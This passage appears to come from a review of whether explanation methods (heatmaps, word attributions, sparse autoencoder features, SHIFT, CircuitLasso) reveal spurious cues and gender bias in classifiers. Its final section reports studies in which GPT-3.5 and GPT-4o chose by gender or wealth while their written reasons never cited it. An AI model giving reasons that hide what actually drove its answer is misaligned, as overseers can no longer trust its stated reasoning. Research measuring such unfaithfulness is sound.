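The third family ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For an X-ray with a tag, the spurious network's most influential pictures included more tagged ones, so an engineer who already suspected that the network relied on the tag could confirm the suspicion. But more of the influential pictures also came from the correct class, which people may take as a sign that the network is sound.

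Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm reliance on a visible cue that the user already suspects. With heatmaps, the user must choose inputs that contain the cue and explain the output for the class associated with it. For a toxicity classifier, that would mean scoring how much each word in posts containing "Muslim" contributes to the label "toxic". The experiments covered only images, but an identity term resembles the tag because it occupies one place in the input, while dialect and tone are more like the blur because they are spread over the whole text.

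### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad, the heatmap method in this study, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. The table gives the median ratings.

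| Participants saw | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious classifier. The researchers conclude that no method was effective without a warning. However, people without a warning who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious classifier a median rating one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions gave both the same median rating. The SmoothGrad and TCAV explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. People who saw influential training pictures gave both classifiers a median rating of 3, with or without a warning, so these explanations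 did not help them distinguish the two.

### A detector that finds what people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) challenged these conclusions in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between families of explanation. To show this, they simulated perfect heatmaps, which scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure, and heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.965. A useless method could therefore get a score that looks excellent.

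Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier, here called the detector. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture), they trained 200 networks to recognise simple shapes, 100 that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. The detector was trained on explanations from 140 of these networks to tell which kind of network each explanation came from. The researchers then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

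| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training pictures | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

With three-dimensional shapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of pictures that did not contain the cue and belonged to a class the cue was not associated with. A person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a great deal of information about spurious cues, and that researchers should look for ways to extract it.

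The two studies conflict much less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues found that people could not use explanations to detect an unknown cue, and Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often cannot see the information. The detector had been trained on 70 networks that relied on exactly that cue, so the cue was not unknown to it in any practical sense. An auditor with a single toxicity classifier has no such collection and would need to know the cue to build one. A more convincing experiment would train the detector on networks that rely on the square and test it on networks that rely on the stripe.

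### Planted words in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted cues in two collections of film reviews and in the Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They invented words that did not occur in these texts, inserted them into copies of some examples, and set the label according to a rule. The copies made each collection 20% larger.

They tried three rules. In the first and simplest, one invented word meant label 0 and another meant label 1, much as a classifier might learn to treat "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity. In the second, those words determined the label only if a third invented word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label. Real classifiers learn such combinations too. For example, "3 out of 10" in a film review reveals the rating, which "3" alone does not.

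To check whether the networks relied on the rule, the researchers tested each one on examples in which only the rule could predict the label. Networks trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than chance. Both kinds did about equally well on ordinary text, so testing accuracy on that text alone would not have revealed the difference.

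They scored attribution methods by precision and rank. Precision is the share of planted words among the top $k$ words in the ranking, where $k$ is the number of planted words that matter. Rank is how far down the list you have to go to find them all. If a review contains two such words and a method ranks them first and seventh, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 7.

Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly even with simple rules, while a method that earlier researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Small choices could greatly affect the results, such as whether to explain the probability or the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The methods can also contradict one another on ordinary text. For one film review, the L2 norm of the gradient ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, gradient times input and LIME ranked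 it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in between. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have found support for either answer.

Bastings and colleagues, like Adebayo and colleagues, found that some methods could point to a known cue in an input that contained it, and that the result depended on the method and the cue. Bastings and colleagues did not test whether a person would recognise the cue. A person would easily notice an invented word at the top of a list but might overlook "football". Bastings and colleagues also doubt that anyone could work out even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. Precision and rank do not count false alarms, so a method could score well on both and still highlight identity terms that a classifier ignores.

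### Correcting decisions that look biased

A person who sees that a classifier relied on "she" might overrule it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), using classifiers that predicted occupations from short biographies. The explanations highlighted the words that a recommendation depended on. The highlighted words affected how fair people thought the classifier was, which was related to how often they followed its recommendations.

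*When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's university summary of the study, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gendered words instead of words relevant to the job. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others. People were responding to whether a decision looked biased, which was a poor guide to whether it was wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such explanations do not reliably make outcomes fairer.

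In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained networks to tell doctors from nurses in photographs and examined 200 heatmaps for each network. They counted a heatmap as showing bias if it highlighted the face, the hair or headwear typical of one gender. For a network trained only on male doctors and female nurses, 38 heatmaps showed bias, and half of those predictions were wrong. For a network trained on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, 32 heatmaps showed bias, but only 7 of those predictions were wrong, so reversing all 32 would have corrected 7 mistakes and introduced 25.

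Reversing the predictions that looked biased would have helped some people and harmed others. In the network trained on male doctors and female nurses, 7 of the 8 such predictions about female doctors were wrong, compared with 3 of the 10 about male doctors. Relying on gender gives the right answer for people who fit the stereotype, so a reader who knows only that the network used the face cannot tell whether its prediction is wrong.

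Proxies cause the opposite problem, because a decision that depends on one may not look biased. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people notice when a model used group membership directly, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, explanations also made people more likely to agree with the model's biased decisions. Telling people about the bias helped, which suggests that a reader who sees the name of a women's college highlighted may need someone to point out that it reveals gender.

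Even a completely faithful explanation may not be enough to expose a model's flaws. Adebayo and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people saw the exact coefficients of linear models that predicted house prices, but still found it hard to identify the models' mistakes. A more recent study of parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), reports that explanations made decisions fairer, so the effect may depend on the kind of explanation and the decision.

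### Estimating how strong a bias is

An auditor often needs to know how strong a bias is as well as whether it exists. Tong and Kagal trained five versions of their network on pictures with different proportions of men and women. In the table, a ratio of 3:1 means three male doctors for every female doctor and three female nurses for every male nurse. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women in the same occupation, averaged over the two occupations. The last column is the difference between TCAV's scores for the concepts "man" and "woman".

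| Male to female doctors | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Heatmaps showing bias | TCAV difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 1:1 | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

(The researchers' accuracy figures for the 1:1 network imply a gap of 4.0 rather than 2.0, which makes little difference here.)

The accuracy gap varied widely, but the share of heatmaps showing bias hardly changed. With 200 heatmaps per network, chance could explain the difference between 16% and 20%. TCAV separated the balanced network from the other four, but it gave the network with a gap of 3.7 points a higher score than the one with a gap of 25.9 points.

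Faces probably contribute a little to the predictions of any such network, so some heatmaps will highlight them even when the training data is balanced. An auditor who finds that 19% of heatmaps show bias would need to know how many to expect from an unbiased network. Tong and Kagal had an unbiased network for comparison, but an auditor usually does not have one.

Tong and Kagal also tried a measure that combined heatmaps with errors. Among the predictions whose heatmaps showed bias, they calculated the share that were wrong in each group and compared the groups. This measure followed the accuracy gap more closely, but it requires the correct occupation and gender for each picture, which an auditor could use to calculate the accuracy gap directly. They also found that judging a heatmap took about as much work as labelling the picture by gender, so heatmaps saved no effort when only one attribute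 was in question.

Heatmaps could save work by exposing several biases at once. To test this, the researchers trained a network to tell basketball players from volleyball players on data in which both gender and a red jersey were correlated with basketball. Most heatmaps highlighted the jersey and shorts, which made the effect of gender hard to estimate. A strong, harmless-looking cue could therefore hide a weaker one that matters more to the auditor.

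### Explanations of unequal quality

An explanation method may also work better for one group than for another. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, applied six attribution methods to five language models, four based on BERT plus GPT-2. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". Some tasks required the model to identify the gender in the sentence, and another required it to decide whether the sentence expressed a gender stereotype. They also used criminal records rewritten as text, which were not paired.

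The researchers compared the explanations for male and female texts on seven measures: four of faithfulness, two of complexity, which depends on how many words share the credit for a prediction, and one of sensitivity, which is how much the explanation changes after a slight change to the input. All six explanation methods could differ significantly between the genders, even when the models were trained only on balanced data. The researchers conclude that the explanation methods are mainly responsible for the differences.

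If explanations are less faithful for texts about women, an auditor may miss biased decisions about women while catching similar ones about men. But a statistically significant difference can be small, and balanced data does not guarantee that a model treats both genders the same way. For example, a model that sorts sentences by gender could look only for female words and label everything else male. The word "she" would then explain a female label, while a male label would depend on the absence of female words, which is hard to show by highlighting. Even a perfect attribution method would then produce different explanations for the two genders.

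In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) propose as a general standard that explanations should not depend on group among people with the same relevant features. They give the example of two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both get the loan, but in the explanations, debt counts more heavily against one of them. This difference could come from the model or from an explanation method that works less well for one group, so the auditor would also need a swap test.

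### When an explanation rules anything out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematically what someone can conclude about a model's other predictions from an explanation of one prediction. It assumes that the method computes the explanation exactly.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models that the auditor considers possible. Once the auditor sees the prediction for an input $x_0$, only the models that make the same prediction remain. Call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models that would also give the same explanation. Now draw a random sample $S$ of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

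$$P\Big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}\big|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}\big|_S\Big) > 0,$$

where $\mathcal{F}|_S$ is the set of all combinations of predictions that models in $\mathcal{F}$ can make on the sample. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a combination of predictions that was possible before.

For a linear model, the gradient passes this test because the gradient and the prediction at one point determine the whole model. If the auditor knows only that the model is smooth, the gradient at $x_0$ rules out nothing about the predictions on the other inputs in the sample. Any smooth function with the right prediction at $x_0$ can be given any gradient there by changing it only in a tiny region around $x_0$. That region can exclude every other input in the sample, so the predictions on those inputs stay the same.

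The same holds for other methods. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the auditor knows a limit on the depth. Counterfactual explanations, which give an input with a different label, are uninformative for deep trees and for continuous functions in general. They become informative if the input is guaranteed to be the closest one with a different label, because every closer input must then have the original label. The search methods used in practice do not provide this guarantee. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not change the negative results, because the same kind of local change can satisfy each one.

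In an earlier experiment that fits this pattern, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words per review, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. The experiment provides little evidence about how well LIME works on a large network.

Under the theorems' strict standard, an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty. The set $\mathcal{F}$ may include functions with strange local behaviour that ordinary training would hardly ever produce. An auditor who finds "Muslim" at the top of the list for a thousand harmless posts may have good reason to suspect bias, even though some conceivable model would give the same lists and treat every other post fairly. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work and accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

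Their proofs also concern tables of numbers and do not carry over directly to text. They assume that a random sample will almost never contain one exact point, whereas a short post such as "I am a gay man" can occur more than once. The practical advice is still relevant. An auditor who wants to draw firm conclusions from an explanation needs further information about the model, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change between similar inputs.

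## Finding and removing gender features inside the network

Word scores can miss a bias that is spread over many small clues, but those clues may all affect the same few numbers inside the network. Each layer turns a text into activations, lists of numbers that it passes to the next layer, and some pattern in those numbers may represent "this person is a woman" no matter which words suggested it. A developer who found that pattern could see the classifier's reliance on gender in one place and remove it without listing the clues.

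### Containing information and using it

A network can contain information about gender without using it. Researchers usually check for this information with a probe, a simple model trained to predict gender from the network's activations. To find out whether a classifier uses the information, they have to look at the classifier's output, for example by changing the activations and seeing whether the prediction changes.

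Suppose the last layer of an invented network produces only two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the second, $h_2$, measures how much of the biography is about nursing. The score for "nurse" is

$$s = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2.$$

If $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, the classifier ignores gender. If both weights are 1, being a woman adds one point to the score. A probe would predict gender perfectly in both cases, because it depends on $h_1$ and $h_2$, not on the weights. Similarly, De-Arteaga and colleagues predicted gender from edited biographies, which showed that the text still contained gender information but not how much the occupation classifier used it.

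### Asking people which internal features are relevant

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people inspect a trained classifier's internal features and switch off the irrelevant ones. The classifiers used were small convolutional networks, which look for short phrases. Each had 30 internal features, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. A word cloud for each feature showed the training phrases that activated it, with those that activated it most strongly in the largest type.

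The last layer combines the 30 feature values, $f$, into a probability for each label:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)f + b\big).$$

Here $W$ holds the weight that each label gives to each feature, $b$ holds constants, and $Q$ starts as a table of ones that multiplies $W$ entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in $Q$ to zero disables the feature. The researchers then retrained only the last layer on the original data.

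The researchers first tested whether people could judge features from word clouds. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features that people rated worst raised the F1 score slightly, from 0.732 to 0.743, while disabling the ten rated best lowered it to 0.676, so the ratings reflected how useful the features were. The method was less successful with recurrent networks, which read words in order, perhaps because the word clouds described their features poorly.

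In the gender test, the networks had to tell surgeons from nurses in biographies, or abusive tweets from harmless ones in Waseem and Hovy's collection. Ten crowd workers looked at each feature's word cloud and chose the label it was relevant to, or "it could be either". The researchers told them not to treat gendered words as evidence for a label. They then disabled a feature unless most of the workers chose the label the network used it for.

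They measured bias by comparing error rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women. For false positives, the gap is

$$\text{FPED} = |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{male}}| + |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{female}}|,$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of all harmless posts, 4% of those that mention men and 15% of those that mention women, the gap is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. The gap for false negatives works the same way. The table shows averages over three networks per task.

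| Features disabled | Biographies, false positive gap | Biographies, false negative gap | Tweets, false positive gap | Tweets, false negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Crowd workers' choice | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Stricter rule | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

On biographies, disabling about 11 of the 30 features based on the workers' answers more than halved the false negative gap, while the F1 score fell only from 0.950 to 0.934. But the workers had kept features that responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which combine gender with genuine evidence. The researchers therefore asked one annotator to disable every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, even if they also concerned the occupation. This reduced the bias further but disabled only 12 features on average,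 so the improvement came mostly from a better choice of features. The F1 score was almost unchanged at 0.933.

The workers' choices made the networks more biased on tweets and also on Wikipedia comments, which the networks had not trained on. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and also mention women. Retraining the last layer without the disabled features may have given these mixed features more weight. Under the stricter rule, the annotator disabled 18 features and both gaps on tweets fell below their original values, but the F1 score dropped from 0.783 to 0.743. On the Wikipedia comments, the false positive gap stayed close to its original value.

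The workers' answers were reasonable, since "these girls are terrible" is relevant to abuse. But the network had one feature for both the insult and its target, so nobody could remove one and keep the other. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and note that BERT has 768 features before its last layer, so a person checking them would have to read many word clouds.

### Splitting activations into finer features

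A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such mixtures. It is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from a very large set. For a list of activations $x$,

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction in the activations that belongs to feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

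$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises activity, so most features are zero for any given text, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger. Nobody labels the features in advance, so people have to work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each one represented 512 activations using 32,768 possible features. Machine learning researchers interested in AI safety rated how interpretable the features and the network's own neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those that mattered most to a classifier of biographies, the features averaged 81.5 and the neurons 36.0. People without that background might find the features harder to interpret.

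### SHIFT, step by step

Marks and colleagues used these features in SHIFT, a method that removes a classifier's reliance on spurious cues. They tested it on an extreme case from the Bias in Bios collection, where every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender and profession predicted the label equally well, so the labels didn't favor one over the other. The classifier was a linear model whose input was Pythia's activations averaged over the words of the biography.

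Next, the researchers looked for the features that affected the classifier's output. For a biography $x$ with label $y$, the effect of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IE}_i(x) = m\big(x \mid f_i = 0\big) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x),$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. If setting a feature to zero lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is 0.51 − 0.11, or about 0.41. Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so they estimated it from gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero, much as integrated gradients do for words. This left 67 features with a large enough effect.

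The researchers then examined the 67 features by hand. For each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most and at the words that Pythia became more or less likely to predict without it. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

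They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is the share of predictions that would be right if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman".

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
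| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy measures how closely the classifier's output follows gender. A classifier that used only gender would score 100%, and one that used only profession would score 50%.

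Profession accuracy and gender accuracy together also show who benefited. Let $s$ be the accuracy on people who fit the stereotype (male professors and female nurses) and $t$ the accuracy on everyone else. Then profession accuracy is $(s+t)/2$ and gender accuracy is $(s+1-t)/2$, because labeling a male nurse a professor counts as predicting his gender correctly. Solving for the original classifier gives $s$ = 99.3% and $t$ = 24.5%. With SHIFT, $s$ falls to 92.5% and $t$ rises to 84.5%. With retraining, they are 95.1% and 91.1%. The method therefore made the classifier slightly less accurate for people who fit the stereotype and much more accurate for everyone else.

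The original classifier and the one trained on balanced data show that a classifier can have access to information without using it. Both read activations from the same unchanged language model, so the same information about gender was available to both, and a probe on those activations could not have distinguished the two classifiers. Yet the original classifier's output matched gender 87.4% of the time, while the second's matched it 49.4% of the time, no better than chance.

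For the same reason, SHIFT's gender accuracy of 54.0% does not show that all gender information is gone from the activations. The autoencoders did not reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and SHIFT leaves that remainder in place. Gender accuracy fell slightly after the classifier was retrained on the biased data. This is some reassurance, because the classifier could have gone back to using gender if it were still easy to read from the activations.

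The comparison with neurons supports using autoencoders. Even when they used gender labels to choose which neurons to remove, the researchers got much worse results than with SHIFT. They abandoned an attempt to choose neurons by hand because they could interpret hardly any of them. Choosing autoencoder features by hand matched choosing them with labels in profession accuracy and beat it in worst-group accuracy.

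Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove cues without knowing in advance what they are. Their experiment only partly tests this. The method used no gender labels, but the people who judged the features had set up the correlation with gender themselves. Adebayo and colleagues' study of X-ray classifiers showed that confirming a suspected cue can be much easier than noticing an unexpected one. A fairer test would give the 67 features to someone who did not know what was wrong with the classifier.

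### Replacing the human judge with a probe

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. They train a biased classifier as before, then train a probe to predict the spurious label, such as gender. They set to zero the autoencoder features that contribute most to the probe, usually 20 of them, and measure how much the classifier improves:

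$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

Each $A$ is accuracy on the intended task, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that task. A score of 1 means that removing the features raised accuracy to that classifier's level. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia-70M, although it removed 55 features and a person chose them.

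The test covers four pairs of occupations in which gender is the spurious cue: professors and nurses, architects and journalists, surgeons and psychologists, and attorneys and teachers. Four more pairs use product reviews, where the spurious cue is whether the review is positive. This is broader than testing a single pair, but the cue still correlates perfectly with the label in the training data.

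Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time, performed best on this test. It reproduced the activations slightly less accurately than some others, so reconstruction accuracy did not reliably indicate how well an autoencoder separates gender from profession. On the smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka autoencoders had no such advantage.

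For most other designs, a larger set of features made the score worse. The researchers suggest that a broad feature splits into many narrow ones as the set grows, so removing 20 of them leaves more of the concept behind. A broad feature can also have arbitrary gaps. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest because narrower features respond to those instead. If the same happens with gender, a feature that looks like "words about women" could miss some of those words, and removing it would leave part of the classifier's reliance on gender in place.

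The automatic test needs gender labels to train the probe, so it can't find a cue that nobody has thought of. A probe also selects features because they contain information about gender, whether or not they are genuine evidence. It could therefore mark for removal a midwifery feature that a person would probably keep.

Rare concepts cause another problem, because an autoencoder trained on general text may have no feature for them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, train a general autoencoder further on text from the area of interest. For the biographies, they used five examples to find similar passages in a large collection of text, about 8 million tokens in all. They report that using these specialised autoencoders in SHIFT increased worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. However, they used labels from balanced data to help choose the features, and chose how many to remove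 by measuring profession accuracy on held-out examples. SHIFT was designed for developers who have no such labels, so those developers may not see the same gain.

### A faster search, and some simple competitors

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace SHIFT's estimates of causal effect with a regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, takes the autoencoder features $z$ from one layer, averaged over the text, and finds weights $A$ that predict the label $y$:

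$$\hat{A} = \underset{A}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(y, A^{\top}z) + \lambda \sum_i |A_i|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the prediction error. The penalty pushes most weights to zero or close to it. A person then reads the features with the largest weights and removes those about gender. The result is itself a linear classifier, so the weights show exactly how it uses each feature, as with "henry" in the newsgroup model.

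On Gemma-2-9B, the largest model tested, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908. These times exclude reading the features by hand, which is probably the slower part. The table compares accuracy on professors and nurses for two Gemma models.

| Method | Profession, 2B (%) | Worst group, 2B (%) | Profession, 9B (%) | Worst group, 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
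| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |
| Keyword similarity | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| Linear probing | 90.5 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Removing features without retraining worked much less well on Gemma than on Pythia. On the 2B model, SHIFT lowered gender accuracy from 79.5% to 51.6% but raised profession accuracy by only about three points. Gender accuracy near 50% alone therefore does not show success, because random guessing would give the same score. The original classifier could rely on gender for every training example, so it probably gave too little weight to features about the profession. Retraining corrects those weights and produced most of the improvement.

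Yin and colleagues describe gender accuracy as how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's representation. But their figures for Pythia must measure how much the classifier uses gender information, rather than how much the network contains. They repeat these figures from the SHIFT study, where the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data share the same activations but differ by 38 points in gender accuracy.

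The simpler methods come close to SHIFT and CircuitLasso with retraining, and are far better than either without retraining. Keyword similarity (formally, concept bottleneck probing) doesn't need an autoencoder. In the version tested on Pythia, the developer lists 20 words about the two professions, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". The method measures how similar a biography's activations are to each word's, and trains a linear classifier on the 20 similarities. On the 9B model, it matched the worst-group accuracy of CircuitLasso with retraining. Linear probing, which trains a linear classifier on a small number of autoencoder features, did about as well.

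The keyword method may be good enough for a developer who only wants a fairer classifier of professors and nurses. The developer has to specify the genuine evidence, which is easy for these two professions but much harder for toxicity, where "disgusting" can be an insult or part of an objection to one. The method also builds a new classifier without showing what the old one relied on. For an audit, the main advantage of SHIFT and CircuitLasso is that they give the developer a list of features to inspect.

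The perfect correlation between gender and profession in these experiments makes it hard to predict how the methods would do on ordinary data. It makes the test harder because the training labels cannot help to separate gender from profession. But it also makes the gender features easier to find, because a classifier that relies so heavily on gender gives them a large effect. In the full collection, where some surgeons are women and some nurses are men, a classifier might rely on gender only slightly for each occupation. The relevant features could then fall below the threshold for inspection, and a person would have many more features to judge.

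### When bias and knowledge share the same neurons

Removing gender from a network can also damage knowledge that a task needs. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) distinguish factual gender, such as the link between "woman" and "she", from stereotypical gender, such as the link between "nurse" and "she". They built prompts for both kinds and tested two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, on predicting the next word. For example, "The sister is nice, isn't" tests factual gender, and "The nurse is nice, isn't" tests stereotypical gender.

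For each type of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connections inside the model) that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour. They then tried each circuit on the other types of prompt. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from a stereotyped word, such as "nurse", fully reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts that required inferring gender from a pronoun. Circuits for words with a factual gender, such as "sister", also worked well on stereotyped words.

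Some overlap is expected because both tasks end with the model producing a gendered word. Circuits transferred better between prompts that asked for the same kind of answer. Circuits for stating a person's gender recovered an average of 77.2% of the behaviour on other prompts of that kind, and 72.9% on prompts that asked for a pronoun. The difference is small, so a shared type of answer probably explains only part of the overlap.

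Veloso and Schütze found the same entanglement in individual neurons. When they switched off the neurons most important for stereotyped predictions, the models became much worse at predicting factual gender. Some bias tests did not reveal this damage, because a model that no longer connects "nurse" with "she" looks less biased even if it also no longer connects "woman" with "she". They conclude that switching off neurons is an unreliable way to remove gender bias.

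This result does not directly contradict SHIFT, which removes autoencoder features and worked much better with them than with neurons. The experiments also concern models that predict words, while a classifier of professors and nurses does not need to match pronouns to "woman". A hate speech classifier, however, has to identify the target to recognise an attack on women that refers to them only as "they" or "females". A feature about women may therefore be part of the genuine evidence in a hateful post and a spurious cue in a friendly one. Setting that feature to zero for every post would remove the evidence along with the spurious cue.

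## Written reasons from language models used as classifiers

A developer can use a language model as a classifier without training it for the task, by asking it whether a post is hateful and why. A written reason such as "this post attacks Muslims as a group" is easier to read than a list of word scores or internal features. It can also describe tone or context, which no single word conveys.

### A reason is another output

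The model writes its reason as it writes any other text, by predicting one word after another. If it gives the label first, the reason cannot have affected the label. If it reasons step by step before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning), the label can depend on the reasoning. But the model still has access to the post when it chooses the label, so it may use a feature of the post that its reasoning never mentions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls it unlikely that such reasons reflect genuine introspection.

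Word scores are harder to use on a model that reasons before it answers. Wang and colleagues left step-by-step reasoning out of their comparison of attribution methods because the scores mostly highlighted the reasoning instead of the post.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasons can hide social bias. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Turpin's team used ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence about each. A model that chose by stereotype could then cite that evidence as its reason.

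Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of good qualities. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In its reasons, GPT-3.5 often cited age, skills and character but never gender. After the swap, one reason it gave was that a 54-year-old probably had more experience, although it had usually rejected the 54-year-old man.

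To measure this kind of mismatch, the researchers compare two quantities for each concept in a question, such as gender or age. The causal effect, CE, is how much the model's distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes, and is zero if nothing shifts. The implied effect, EE, is the share of written reasons that cite the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across the concepts $C_1, \dots, C_M$ in question $x$:

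$$F(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{CE}(x, C_m),\ \text{EE}(x, C_m)\big)_{m=1,\dots,M}.$$

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping at a bake sale, and the model had to choose which was incompetent or answer "undetermined". The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but none of its written reasons mentioned wealth. All of them cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. The faithfulness score was −0.34.

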